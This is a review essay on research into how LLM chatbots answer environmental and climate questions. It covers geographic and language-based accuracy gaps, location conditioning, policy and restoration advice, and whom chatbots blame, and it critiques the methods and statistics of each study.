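In the best-known study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of inhabited places and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. Where the right answer was known, they compared the model's ranking of places with the true one using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best results were 0.89 for average temperature and 0.84 for annual rainfall. A model with a high score could still be wrong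 by several degrees about every place, because rho measures only whether the places are in the right order.

Manvi and colleagues also asked for ratings of matters such as the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of the people in each place. They argue that a fair model would refuse, rate every place the same or answer at random. The ratings instead rose with infant survival, which the researchers used as a sign of living conditions, with a rho of up to 0.70. Most of Africa came out badly. To compare models, they calculated a bias score:

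bias = *ρ* × MAD × *a*²

Here *ρ* is the rank correlation with living conditions, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *a* is the share of prompts that the model answered, so a model that refuses half the time gets a quarter of the score it would otherwise have. GPT-4 Turbo was significantly less biased than Gemini Pro. The models did well on the study's environmental questions, and the bias against poorer places appeared in judgements about people.

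Kerche and colleagues cite one earlier study that found models were more accurate about national statistics, such as unemployment, for countries with stronger economies, and another that found they used a higher proportion of positive words about more developed countries. An answer about pollution in Lagos could in principle be both less accurate and less positively worded, though neither study tested such an answer.

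A more recent paper, *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), measures how willing models are to choose between two countries or their people without any grounds for choosing, so its results are not evidence of the same bias. It tested ten models on 100 questions, such as which of two equally talented football teams, Spain or India, would win. The score is the share of questions on which the model picked a side, multiplied by ten. GPT-3.5 scored 9.5, GPT-4o 5.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5. A model that always picked the poorer country would score 10, as would one that chose at random, so the score doesn't show which regions a model prefers. None of the sample questions concerns the environment. The tests date from July to September 2024, and each model answered each question only once.

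### What happens when the prompt gives a location

Some chatbot services automatically add the user's location to the conversation. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested how this affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. They ran 100 open-ended requests for each of 193 countries, putting the country in a short user profile, in the standing instructions or in both, and counted how often the answers mentioned the country.

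The models almost never named the user's country when they were not given a location (at most 0.04% of answers). Claude Sonnet 4.6 named it in 16.0% of answers when the location was in the user profile and in 3.8% when it was in the standing instructions. The small open model Llama 3.1-8B had the highest rate, 31.7%, when the location was in both. When a user in Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide in Kiribati. Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to as much as 2.9%. The models named countries in Oceania most often and generally named those in Asia least often.

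None of this work tested answers about the environment. Location matters in most questions about floods or drought, and the user would want the chatbot to take it into account. But a place name can make a general answer look local. If a chatbot tells someone in Kiribati that "communities in Kiribati should protect their coasts", it has added only the country's name. A coder who accepted place names as local detail would count that answer as specific, and the user might too. Col and Chan searched only for explicit references to the place, so their method would also miss a change in the advice itself.

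Naming a location can also improve an answer, as in the temperature test, where place names reduced the stronger models' errors. The two results are consistent. A place name helps when the training text connects it with facts about the place. Where those facts are missing, the name may add only associations, such as tides for an island state. The country named in a prompt also changes which experts a model lists.

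### Climate policy advice for particular countries

Giving policy advice takes more local knowledge than reporting a temperature, since a good recommendation depends on a country's power stations, public finances and laws. There is little research on chatbots' policy advice. In a student project, *Evaluating Contextual Bias in LLM-Generated Climate Change Policy Recommendations*, Mabena and Moyo (2026) asked whether models give South Africa advice that suits the Global North. They gave three models (Aya Expanse, Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B) material from South African and British newspaper articles on climate change and asked for policies in various scenarios. They then judged the policies for bias and feasibility, and trained a classifier to decide whether each one applied to South Africa.

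According to the project's abstract, region-specific recommendations were hard to produce because data were limited and the two countries' climate vocabulary differed. The abstract gives no figures for how often the advice was unsuitable. The design is sensible because the same model can be compared on two sets of material, but without results the project is weak evidence that chatbots give South Africa advice suited to Britain.

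*AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) describes a system that retrieves documents from the United Nations climate conferences and uses small models to write policy scenarios for the region. When other LLMs graded the scenarios, their scores agreed strongly with a human evaluator's on faithfulness to the documents, but only weakly on relevance to the question. Automatic grading could therefore approve a scenario that follows the conference texts but is of no use in Ghana. The researchers warn that the scenarios may not match the region's climate and energy priorities, though they did not measure how well they match. They propose adding national climate reports.

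### What local data change

When few texts describe a place, giving the model data about it can help. *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration*, by Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues, describes ClimSight, a system that does this. Given a question and a pair of coordinates, ClimSight looks up the location's soil, elevation, land use and past disasters, adds climate projections and passages from scientific reports, and has a model write the answer. On 30 questions about places around the world, GPT-4o averaged 3.8 out of 5 with ClimSight and 3.0 without it. Completeness rose from 2.2 to 3.2 and accuracy from 2.9 to 3.7. Clarity and coherence rose only from 4.1 to 4.4, because the answers without local data were already well written. However, those answers were often too vague to use. For example, one stated that average temperatures "may increase by 1-5 °C".

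The size of the improvement is doubtful because an LLM scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer from another model running on ClimSight. Researchers checked the reference answers, but ClimSight's own answers still had an advantage. Williams, Abele and colleagues (2026) built a prototype chatbot on Britain's official climate projections. In *Developing trustworthy AI for climate services at scale*, they say there has been little research into whether such tools are useful to their users.

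A chatbot with local climate figures can still misjudge local conditions. When the researchers asked ClimSight about growing wheat near Marrakech, GPT-4o reported that the average August temperature would rise from 35.1 °C in the 2020s to 36.8 °C in the 2040s, and warned that the crop could suffer heat stress and lower yields. But Moroccan farmers sow wheat in late autumn and harvest it by early summer, so no wheat is growing in August. The system had retrieved local temperatures but not the local farming calendar. An investor abroad might miss this mistake, which a local grower would spot at once.

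Ordinary web search helps less reliably than a purpose-built database. *LocalBench* (2025) tests knowledge of US counties, including their geography and natural environment. GPT-4.1 with web search scored only 35.6 in one set of results and 15.5 in another, and search reportedly raised the score in one set and lowered it in the other. Kerche and colleagues cite a study of cultural knowledge in which Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate but also more likely to choose stereotyped answers.

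For some places, the data a chatbot could retrieve are poor. Mozaffari and colleagues cite research that found seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in low-income countries. In the Amazon, the ERA5 climate dataset relies on land-use maps that do not change over time, so it misses the effects of deforestation and shows weaker climate trends than weather stations do. A chatbot that used ERA5 data could therefore understate how much the climate has changed around a newly cleared forest.

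## How answers change with the language of the question

Many of the places that chatbots answer questions about least accurately are also places where people speak languages with little text online. If chatbots are also less accurate in those languages, people there face both problems. The main test of accuracy across languages on climate questions is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by University College London (UCL) and UNESCO, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026.

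### The UNESCO and UCL report

Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that the researchers used nine sets of climate and environmental questions, two of which they developed for the study. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that they tested up to 33 models, but only five of these in 13 languages. They also tested how 15 models reacted when users disputed correct answers.

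Most of the scores below come from Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which reprints the UN News account of the report. The figure for single policies comes from *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Das (2026) also reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that models did relatively well on single policies.

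| Task | Accuracy | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Answering textbook climate questions | 88–96% | The best |
| Estimating the effect of one policy | Up to 94.5% | The best |
| Judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | 71–77% | The best |
| Judging whether two policies together do more, less or the same as their separate effects | 33.8% | Average |

The table makes the drop look steeper than it is, because the last figure is an average and the others describe the best models. The tasks also differ in how much a model can gain by guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is

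score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

The question about two policies has three possible answers, so guessing would get 33.3% right on average. Even if all 656 policy questions in the study were about pairs of policies, a score of 33.8% would amount to only about three more right answers than guessing would give. A model that guessed on all 656 would score between about 30% and 37% in 19 tries out of 20, so a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. If the task of judging evidence was a choice between two options, the formula implies that a model that scored 74% answered just under half of the questions without guessing.

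The models could have scored at chance level without guessing. If each of the three answers were correct equally often, a model that always replied "more" would get a third right. Policies often overlap. For example, a coal tax and a solar subsidy may close the same power stations, so together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. Other policies reinforce each other, as when cleaner electricity increases the benefit of electric cars. A model that applied one of these patterns to every pair would have a consistent bias and keep giving users the same wrong advice.

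The researchers took the right answers from En-ROADS, which simulates how policies and technologies affect emissions and warming. Another simulator might give different answers for some pairs, especially those whose combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects.

### Accuracy by language

The five models averaged 88.6% in English and did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese. Global Issues reports lower scores for four languages spoken mainly in South Asia and East Africa.

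| Language | Average accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 114 | – |
| Hindi | 83.6% | 164 | +50 |
| Bengali | 83.6% | 164 | +50 |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 186 | +72 |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 217 | +103 |

Someone who asked these questions in Swahili would get nearly twice as many wrong answers as someone who asked them in English. The English score is close to the scores for textbook questions, so these questions were probably of that kind. If so, the gap could be larger or smaller when a model has to weigh evidence or give advice, and most real climate queries require more than a simple fact.

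The averages don't show how much the models differ. If three of the five models did equally well in English and Swahili, the other two would need an average gap of almost 26 points to produce the overall gap of 10.3. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when it tested what models know about the basics of teaching children to read in two languages, one of them Kiswahili (Swahili). The leading models scored above 90% in both languages, but accuracy fell steeply in smaller and cheaper models, and more so in Kiswahili. If climate questions follow the same pattern, a Swahili speaker with a free or cheap chatbot could get considerably worse answers than the 78.3% suggests, while one with a leading model might see little difference from English.

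The averages also give a wrong treaty date the same weight as wrong advice about a flood. Accuracy scores can also miss omissions, which may be the larger problem in some languages. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (June 2025) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model by checking answers for certain key words and counting incorrect statements. The larger model's answers contained 97% of the key words in English but 77% in Hindi. Its incorrectness scores, where lower is better, were almost the same, at 1.09 in English and 1.13 in Hindi. The Hindi answers were hardly less correct but seem to have left more out, though some of the difference may come from Hindi answers that expressed the same idea in other words.

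### Differences in topics, tone and completeness

Answers in two languages can be equally accurate and still describe climate change differently. *Climate Change Rooted in Language* (Provost, Cardenas and Dash, 2025), a student project at the University of British Columbia, compared GPT-4o's answers in German, Hindi and Spanish to questions about the causes, problems and solutions of climate change. It examined their framing, including topics, phrasing and depth.

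The German answers were concise and put technology and economics ahead of social concerns. The Hindi answers emphasised regional problems such as air pollution and water quality, and gave fewer figures. The Spanish answers were generally less detailed and emphasised personal awareness. In the UNESCO and UCL test, accuracy in Spanish was about the same as in English. The two studies may not have used the same models, but they suggest that chatbots can give less detailed answers in a language even when they score well on accuracy in it.

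The project's abstract gives no counts, so it is unclear how large the differences were or how often they would recur if someone asked again. Provost and colleagues also conclude that the model amplifies the narratives of each language. A poster from the same project, Dash, Cardenas and Provost's *Assessing Large Language Models as Climate Tools*, also covers English and concludes that models reinforce regional biases. Both claims are stronger than the finding that the answers differ. To show amplification, the researchers would have to compare the answers with what people write in each language. Suppose a third of Hindi articles about climate change mention air pollution. GPT-4o would be amplifying that emphasis if two-thirds of its Hindi answers mentioned air pollution, but only reproducing it if a third did.

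De Duro, Franchino and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models*, collected a much larger set of 33,000 English and Italian texts that seven models had written on subjects such as climate change and health misinformation. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers turned the texts into networks of words connected by grammar or meaning to study the associations and emotions around each topic.

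The study found that models given identical prompts differed in style and in their use of pronouns, and that all of them leaned strongly towards positive language. Its main findings do not include a comparison of English with Italian, but researchers could use its dataset, SociaLLMisinformation, to check whether switching from English to Italian changes an answer more than switching chatbots does. If it changes the answer less, the choice of chatbot would matter more to users than the choice of language.

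Chatbots can answer differently even in languages with plenty of text. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in English and five other European languages, using a US government scale for rating language skills. She concluded that the answers varied with the language, and that the variation depended on the subject. Her method relies on expert judgement, so other specialists might rate the same answers differently.

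Many studies use an LLM to grade the answers, and the grader may simply prefer English. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested for this. The researchers collected ten answers from each model to every question in every language. The grader consistently gave lower marks to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers then translated English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even though the grader read them in Hindi. So the answers that models wrote in Hindi were probably worse in content, at least by the grader's standards. The study did not focus on the environment.

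### Possible causes

According to Kitson, the UNESCO and UCL report attributes the differences in accuracy to the amount and quality of training text in each language. The accuracy ranking fits this explanation better than one based on the number of speakers. Hindi has more speakers than French or Portuguese but much less text online, and its score is lower.

An unfamiliar script is a less likely explanation. LLMs process text in short pieces called tokens, and often split text into more tokens when its language was rare in the text developers used to design the system. Baluta lists this as a possible source of differences between languages. But Swahili, which uses the same alphabet as English, scores lowest of the four, below Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which all use other scripts.

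The models may know the facts despite a shortage of Swahili text. If the questions were the same in every language, then on average a model answered at least 103 of every 1,000 correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. Some of the English answers may have been lucky guesses, but in most of these cases the model had probably learned the fact and failed to use it when asked in Swahili.

The results for Llama 3.1 support this. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, the gap between English and Hindi in the share of key words fell from 43 percentage points for the small model to 20 for the large one, and the gap between English and Hebrew fell from 67 to 28. Meta trained both sizes on much the same text, so the amount of text cannot be the only cause. The larger model evidently made better use of the Hindi and Hebrew text in its training data, or of what it had learned in other languages.

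Another possible cause lies in the test itself. Researchers usually write questions in English and translate them, and a clumsy translation can make a question harder or change its meaning. The model would then lose marks for the translator's mistake. Three studies of other subjects suggest that this is not the main cause:

- *mmPISA-bench* (2026) gave two models school test questions in reading and mathematics, in up to 43 languages. Accuracy was no lower on machine translations than on human ones, while differences between languages remained.
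- *Uhura* (2024) used human translators to put science questions into six African languages, including Swahili. The models it tested, which are now old, still did significantly worse than in English.
- *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, and then repeated the Spanish and French versions in a machine translation. Most of the differences between languages remained. The main exception was the gap between Mistral Large's Spanish and English answers on economic questions, which shrank by about 30%.

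Climate questions could still be harder to translate than school mathematics, because terms such as "net zero" may have no settled equivalent in Swahili. To check this, fluent speakers could mark faulty questions, and the researchers could then recalculate the scores without those questions.

Weaker post-training in languages other than English is the hardest cause to isolate. Baluta points out that most of the raters whose preferences shape models speak English. They may reward a full, well-organised answer in English thousands of times and rarely see one in Swahili. That would fit the evidence that some answers are less complete without being much less correct. If this is the cause, models trained specifically for many languages, such as Cohere's Aya family, should do better. But in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Aya's answers were still worse in Swahili than in English.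 This suggests that training for many languages does not remove the gap by itself, though Aya may also have had less Swahili than English text to learn from.

Languages with little web text usually have few raters too, so a ranking of languages by accuracy cannot separate the effects of the two shortages. Researchers could do so by testing the same model before and after post-training. If the gap between English and Swahili exists before post-training, it comes from the text. If it appears or widens afterwards, the raters' preferences or the examples used in post-training caused the change.

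### Local adaptation or defect

Differences in factual accuracy between languages are always defects. How much the planet has warmed and carbon dioxide's role in that warming do not depend on who is asking. If a chatbot gets such a fact right in English and wrong in Urdu, Urdu speakers get a worse answer with no offsetting benefit.

Other questions have different right answers in different countries. Someone who wants to report illegal dumping, for example, needs to contact an authority in their own country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) measured how the language of a question, English or Chinese, affects which country's institutions the answer assumes. Answers assumed Chinese institutions more often when the question was in Chinese, and American institutions more often when it was in English. This was true under all three sets of standing instructions and for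 both American and Chinese models.

Tailoring answers to the language of the question helps a user in Shanghai who writes in Chinese, but it can mislead one who writes in English, because the chatbot is then more likely to assume American institutions. Language is a poor guide to location for many other users too. A question in Portuguese about permission to clear land could come from Pará in Brazil or from Lisbon, which have different laws. Many people in Kenya and India can ask in English, in which models are more accurate, or in another language that may bring more local answers. Naming the country in the question would often be better than relying on the language. In the tests that asked for scholars' names, the country mattered far more than the language.

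A developer could make answers more equal across languages by translating every question into English and the answer back. *ClimateGPT* (2024) uses this method because its developers lacked climate data in other languages and wanted consistent quality. The system supported 21 languages besides English, including Bengali but not Hindi, Urdu or Swahili. Translation gives users access to the model's English-language knowledge, but also the examples and priorities of an English answer, so any useful local emphasis would have to come from the question itself.

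Differences in emphasis are harder to judge than differences in facts or laws. Air pollution is a serious problem in northern India, and burning coal contributes to both air pollution and climate change, so it makes sense for GPT-4o to mention air pollution in its Hindi answers. But giving it so much space that readers confuse smog with global warming is a defect. The preference for technology in the German answers could reflect what Germans write about, though readers in Germany may also want to know who would bear the costs. No obvious local reason explains why the Hindi answers contain fewer figures, or why the Spanish ones, which serve readers in some twenty countries, are less detailed.

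One way to tell whether answers differ because of the place or the language is to ask the question in Hindi and then in English with India named as the country. If both answers discuss air pollution, that emphasis probably comes from the place. If only the English answer gives figures for rainfall and crop losses, the Hindi speaker has received a worse answer.

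## Whom chatbots blame and which solutions they propose

Students at the University of British Columbia compared GPT-4o's answers across languages and found that the German ones put technology ahead of social concerns. A larger study from the same university, published by Hamish van der Ven and colleagues in *Environmental Research Letters* in December 2024, found a similar preference in English. It remains the main evidence on whom chatbots blame for environmental problems and which solutions they propose.

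### The study of nine environmental problems

According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), researchers wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and possible solutions of an environmental problem and applied them to nine problems: climate change, deforestation, air pollution, ocean acidification, biodiversity loss, degraded soils, water shortages, shrinking fish stocks and plastic in the sea. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-Instant and Claude 2. Three researchers separately put every prompt on every problem to each chatbot, which gave 1,512 answers. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

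The researchers coded the answers for sources of bias, using a list they had compiled from earlier studies, and counted how often certain words appeared. To measure blame, they counted the actors mentioned in answers to three of the prompts: who causes the problem, who is most responsible for it, and "can you be more specific and name some names". These prompts produced 324 of the answers, 81 per chatbot.

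The table combines the findings reported by Anthropocene and by van der Ven in UBC Magazine.

| Part of the answer | Mentioned often | Mentioned rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Governments, and businesses to a lesser degree | Investors and banks |
| What to do | Public policy, cleaner technology, public awareness and education | Action by businesses or investors, dismantling colonialism, rethinking endless economic growth |
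| Who is vulnerable | Indigenous peoples | Women and Black people |
| What counts as evidence | Figures from Western science, mostly by men in industrialised countries | Local and Indigenous knowledge |

The chatbots blamed governments most and also named them as the party that should fix the problems. They placed some blame on businesses but seldom mentioned them when proposing solutions. Nearly all the answers omitted the term "environmental justice". Van der Ven was surprised by how often the chatbots recommended public awareness and education, which he says overwhelming evidence has shown do not work.

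The newer model from each company was as biased as the older one, but this compares only two versions per company. Word counts also make the comparison harder, because longer answers tend to mention every actor more often. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than GPT-3.5 in the CSIRO restoration audit, and if it did so here too, only the proportions between actors would be comparable.

Three answers to the same question are too few to describe how a chatbot handles one problem. If a chatbot suggested a certain remedy in a tenth of its answers about soil erosion, all three answers would omit it 73% of the time (0.9³). The overall pattern is more reliable because each prompt produced 108 answers across all the problems and chatbots. If a remedy never appeared in 108 independent answers, it would probably appear in fewer than 3% of such answers overall.

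### Weaknesses in the coding and the counts

Coders who work from a list of expected biases will record those biases and overlook others. Someone who thinks chatbots neglect nuclear power, or the cost of climate policy to poor households, could write a different list and might find those omissions in the same 1,512 answers. Van der Ven's findings could all be correct and still give a one-sided picture of what the answers leave out.

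The study also lacks a comparison with texts written by people. Newspapers, school textbooks and government leaflets recommend renewable energy and public education too, and few of them propose an end to economic growth. Without a count from such texts, the study cannot show whether the chatbots narrowed the usual range of remedies or repeated it. Schäfer and colleagues note that studies of how AI-written climate messages affect the public also rarely compare them with human-written ones under similar conditions.

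Counting mentions of governments is also a poor way to measure blame. The sentence "Governments have failed to regulate the companies that cause most of the pollution" mentions governments and companies once each, although it describes the companies as the polluters. A count of "businesses" would miss ExxonMobil or Cargill unless the researchers added company names to it, and a prompt that asks a chatbot for names invites such answers.

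The nine problems also differ in who is most responsible. Governments set catch limits and subsidise fishing fleets, so an answer that blames them for the decline of fisheries may well be right. Plastic in the sea has more to do with packaging companies and poor waste collection. Governments could therefore come first in a count that pools the nine problems even if every answer were fair. To test whether the answers are fair, researchers would need an independent judgement of who is most responsible for each problem, and that judgement would be disputed.

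The near-absence of investors is less open to this doubt, because money from banks and shareholders contributes to almost all of the nine problems. The contribution is indirect, so a short answer can reasonably stop at the company that cleared the forest. But a user who asks who is responsible and then asks for names wants more than that, and an answer that still leaves out investors is incomplete.

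### Whether an incremental remedy is a biased one

The study's best-known finding is that the chatbots proposed incremental solutions, meaning adjustments to existing institutions, and avoided transformative ones that would change economic, social or political structures. Whether this is a bias depends on which solutions one thinks would work.

Van der Ven objects mainly that the chatbots' remedies are too slow, calling them "drastically out of sync with the timeline required to avert environmental crises". If a problem needs deep change within a decade or two, a chatbot that recommends awareness campaigns and better technology misleads its users, even if each measure helps a little. He and his colleagues add that users are unlikely to notice, because a chatbot gives one confident answer in a single box of text, a manner they call "oracular".

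*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, supports part of this case. It criticises "digital solutionism", the belief that technology can solve environmental problems without changes to economic structures, consumption or political power. The report argues that this belief can draw investment, research and political attention away from other measures, such as producing and consuming less. It is discussing enthusiasm for AI projects, and it does not measure the effect. Still, chatbots could have the same effect if millions of people asked them what to do about climate change and read mainly about technology.

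A defender of the chatbots could question the categories, since whether a remedy is incremental often depends on its size. An answer that proposes "a carbon tax" could mean five dollars a tonne, which would adjust the existing economy, or five hundred, which would close whole industries. Small steps can also add up. Solar power spread through subsidies, research grants and yearly improvements in manufacturing, and it has changed how several countries produce electricity.

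The best argument in the chatbots' defense is that recommending measures in proportion to the evidence for them means mostly recommending familiar ones. Governments have used fuel taxes, efficiency standards and renewable energy subsidies for decades, so researchers can measure what these achieved. No country has deliberately given up economic growth to protect the environment, and nobody knows how that would affect emissions, jobs or public support. It would also be odd for a company to have its chatbot urge users everywhere to replace their economic system when voters and experts disagree about doing so.

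Van der Ven could answer that this rule protects the status quo, since an untried policy cannot have a record of success. Global emissions also rose for most of the period in which governments relied on familiar measures. The defender would reply that governments applied those measures too weakly. Neither side can settle this by analysing chatbot answers, because they disagree about economics and politics.

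Some of the findings don't depend on that dispute. For example, whether public awareness campaigns work is a question of fact. If they do little to reduce emissions or pollution, an answer that ranks them near the top is wrong on the scientific evidence, whatever one thinks of capitalism. But van der Ven may have overstated his case on this point. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, start from the premise that limiting climate change requires people to change their behaviour, and that even people who worry about it often misjudge which actions reduce emissions most. Someone who recycles carefully but flies often might benefit from that information, which a general call to "raise awareness" doesn't provide.

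A chatbot can also fail to report a debate, even though it can describe a proposal without endorsing it. If a student asks what solutions people are discussing, an answer that never mentions the argument over economic growth is incomplete, and even a supporter of growth could agree. The same omission is harmless if a city official asks what to do about air pollution next year. Van der Ven's results would be more informative if requests for an overview were separated from requests for advice.

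A chatbot can propose incremental remedies and still favour environmental protection. Models tend to give pro-environmental answers to survey questions. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) put political and economic survey questions to ChatGPT, which called higher taxes on fossil fuels effective and supported subsidies for renewable energy and a ban on selling the least efficient appliances. Asked about personal responsibility, it wrote that individuals contribute through sustainable choices, "raising awareness, and advocating for systemic solutions". That answer combines the remedy van der Ven considers useless with a mention of the kind he wants, but it names no systemic solution. The survey questions already contained the taxes, subsidies and ban, so the answers don't show what ChatGPT would suggest unprompted.

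### Stories about climate change

According to Schäfer and colleagues, a small German study (Sommer and von Querfurth, 2024) found that chatbots' answers follow a uniform plot of "hope and redemption" that agrees with the scientific consensus but neglects climate justice and unequal vulnerability.

In March 2023, the two researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the prompt "Write a story on climate change". They asked for new versions until the stories added nothing that their coding categories did not already cover, which happened after 14 stories. Every story began with "Once upon a time". In the stories, a beautiful planet fell into danger because people burned fossil fuels and cut down forests. Then activists, governments and companies worked together, and the planet healed. Thirteen stories ended well, and the other had an open ending.

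The culprits in the stories were "humans" or "the people of the world", never an industry, a rich country or an economic system. The heroes were more specific and included activists, scientists, companies and governments. The remedies were renewable energy, clean technology, tree planting and lifestyle changes, and none of the stories questioned economic growth. Sommer and von Querfurth call this outlook ecological modernisation, which relies on technical progress and leaves the political and economic order in place.

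In van der Ven's study, by contrast, chatbots put most of the blame on governments. The difference probably comes from the prompts. A chatbot has to name an actor to answer a question beginning with "who", but it can blame everyone in a story. Users who don't ask who is responsible may therefore get an account of climate change in which nobody in particular is to blame.

The researchers also changed the prompt. In November 2023 they collected five ChatGPT stories about "climate justice." These kept the same plot but added much of what had been missing, including villagers who suffered for the actions of people they had never met and the need to share the burden fairly between nations. Stories about a "climate catastrophe" had no happy endings. GPT-3.5's training data had evidently covered justice, but its stories left it out unless the user brought it up. Sommer and von Querfurth point out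 that users can ask for "climate justice" only if they already know the term.

The stories are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because a request for a story invites a fable with simple villains and a happy ending. They were also only about 380 words long, and, like van der Ven's study, this one made no comparison with human work, such as children's books about the climate. The researchers observe that the plot closely resembles how politicians, international organisations and leading newspapers present climate change. If so, ChatGPT was repeating a familiar account that already contained the omission.

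*Silenced by design* (2026), an article in *Discourse & Society*, also concludes that LLMs often reproduce the dominant perspectives of the Global North and marginalise alternative and justice-oriented voices. It argues that this facilitates climate misinformation. The omission alone doesn't establish that, because an answer can leave out a group's perspective without saying anything false. Schäfer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected colonial history even when the researchers asked it to speak for under-represented communities. This suggests that asking for a missing perspective doesn't always bring out what van der Ven found absent.

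### Oil companies and their own publicity

The chatbots in Van der Ven's study mentioned companies less often than governments. In 2024, Global Witness, a group that investigates and campaigns against environmental and human rights abuses, tested what chatbots tell users who ask about particular companies. It asked ChatGPT, Meta AI, Google's Gemini and X's Grok about climate change, oil and gas companies and that year's United Nations climate conference.

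None of the four chatbots denied climate change. In Development and Cooperation's *The profitable business of climate disinformation*, Ava Lee of Global Witness writes that some repeated greenwashing (publicity that makes a company look greener than it is), often quoting directly from oil companies' websites and press releases. Meta AI called TotalEnergies' commitment to sustainability "evident" and described BP as "working towards helping the world reach net zero". Grok was harsher and, in a setting called "fun mode", compared Shell's presence at climate conferences to "inviting Dracula to a blood drive".

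A Sustainable Views news story, which the forum user hatrack (2025) reposted in *AI Vital To Our Future*, adds that the chatbots gave the companies' accounts of their climate efforts the same weight as criticism. Global Witness wanted the answers to convey the industry's "overwhelming failure" to take serious action. Many climate researchers would agree, but that is a judgement, and a chatbot that declined to make it would not necessarily be wrong.

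Meta AI's sentence about TotalEnergies is faulty by any standard, because it presents the company's claim about itself as fact. "TotalEnergies says it is committed to sustainability" would have been accurate. A user could then have compared the claim with the company's spending on new oil fields.

Retrieval could explain much of this. If someone asks what Shell is doing about climate change, the best-matching pages include Shell's own, which the company wrote to answer that question. A chatbot that relies on those pages will repeat their emphasis. But the training text contains the same publicity, so a model without web search could make the same mistake. Ellen Judson, who worked on the investigation, told Sustainable Views that technology companies are "opaque" about how their chatbots choose sources, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

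Both accounts of the test give examples instead of counts, so they don't show how often each chatbot repeated a company's claims. Meta AI and Grok did respond differently, but a chatbot's settings can affect its answers, and Grok's remark came from a mode designed for jokes.

### The same restoration plan everywhere

Chatbots' advice on restoring ecosystems can be judged without taking a view on capitalism, because different ecosystems need different treatment. Pape and Woodrich asked mainstream chatbots for restoration plans for ecosystems across North America. Yadrick (2026), who interviewed them in the podcast *Default Prescriptions*, summarises the usual answer as planting native species and removing invasive plants. The plans focused on vegetation, included little social, cultural or economic context, and were strikingly similar for places that should need very different approaches.

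Planting native species is often good advice, but a river that a dam has cut off from its floodplain needs water first, and a prairie may need regular fires. If a chatbot gives nearly the same plan for such different ecosystems, some of the plans must be unsuitable. An ecologist can see this without taking a position on radical change.

The result matches the first CSIRO audit, in which ChatGPT's suggestions centred on trees. The missing social context also matters in practice, because a plan that leaves out who owns the land, who grazes animals on it and who will pay for weeding in the fifth year can fail even if it names the right species. Pape and Woodrich discuss the risk of "convincingly shallow" answers, which an untrained landowner could easily mistake for a professional plan.

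Pape and Woodrich think the chatbots may be reinforcing narratives that already dominate restoration ecology, so many human plans probably also begin with native plants and weeds. Comparing the chatbots' plans with professionals' plans for the same sites would show whether the chatbots' plans are more alike than the professionals' are.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated van der Ven's 14 prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is an informal test from 2025, in which the climate action group Earth Hero asked seven chatbots about the causes of climate change and the best solutions. According to Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, all seven named greenhouse gases and the burning of fossil fuels as the main causes, an answer that doesn't identify anyone who profits from them. Their solutions included renewable energy, efficiency, electric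 transport and carbon capture.

Earth Hero considers these solutions valid but objects that no chatbot addressed how much emissions would have to fall by 2030 to keep warming within 1.5 °C, a cut it puts at nearly half. This objection is more useful than the complaint that the remedies are conventional. A policy simulator such as En-ROADS, which UNESCO and UCL used, can test whether a list of remedies would meet a stated target, but a remedy like "expand renewable energy" needs a quantity and a date before it can be simulated. If chatbots gave these details, users could judge whether conventional remedies are enough.

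Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok again during the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. Its report, *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), mostly covers how answers changed with the user's beliefs, but a few results concern blame and remedies. When asked about the environmental impact of AI, all three chatbots mentioned criticism of AI companies and also affirmed the companies' significant efforts to support renewable energy. Chatbots had described oil companies in a similar way a year earlier, but now they were describing the industry that makes them.

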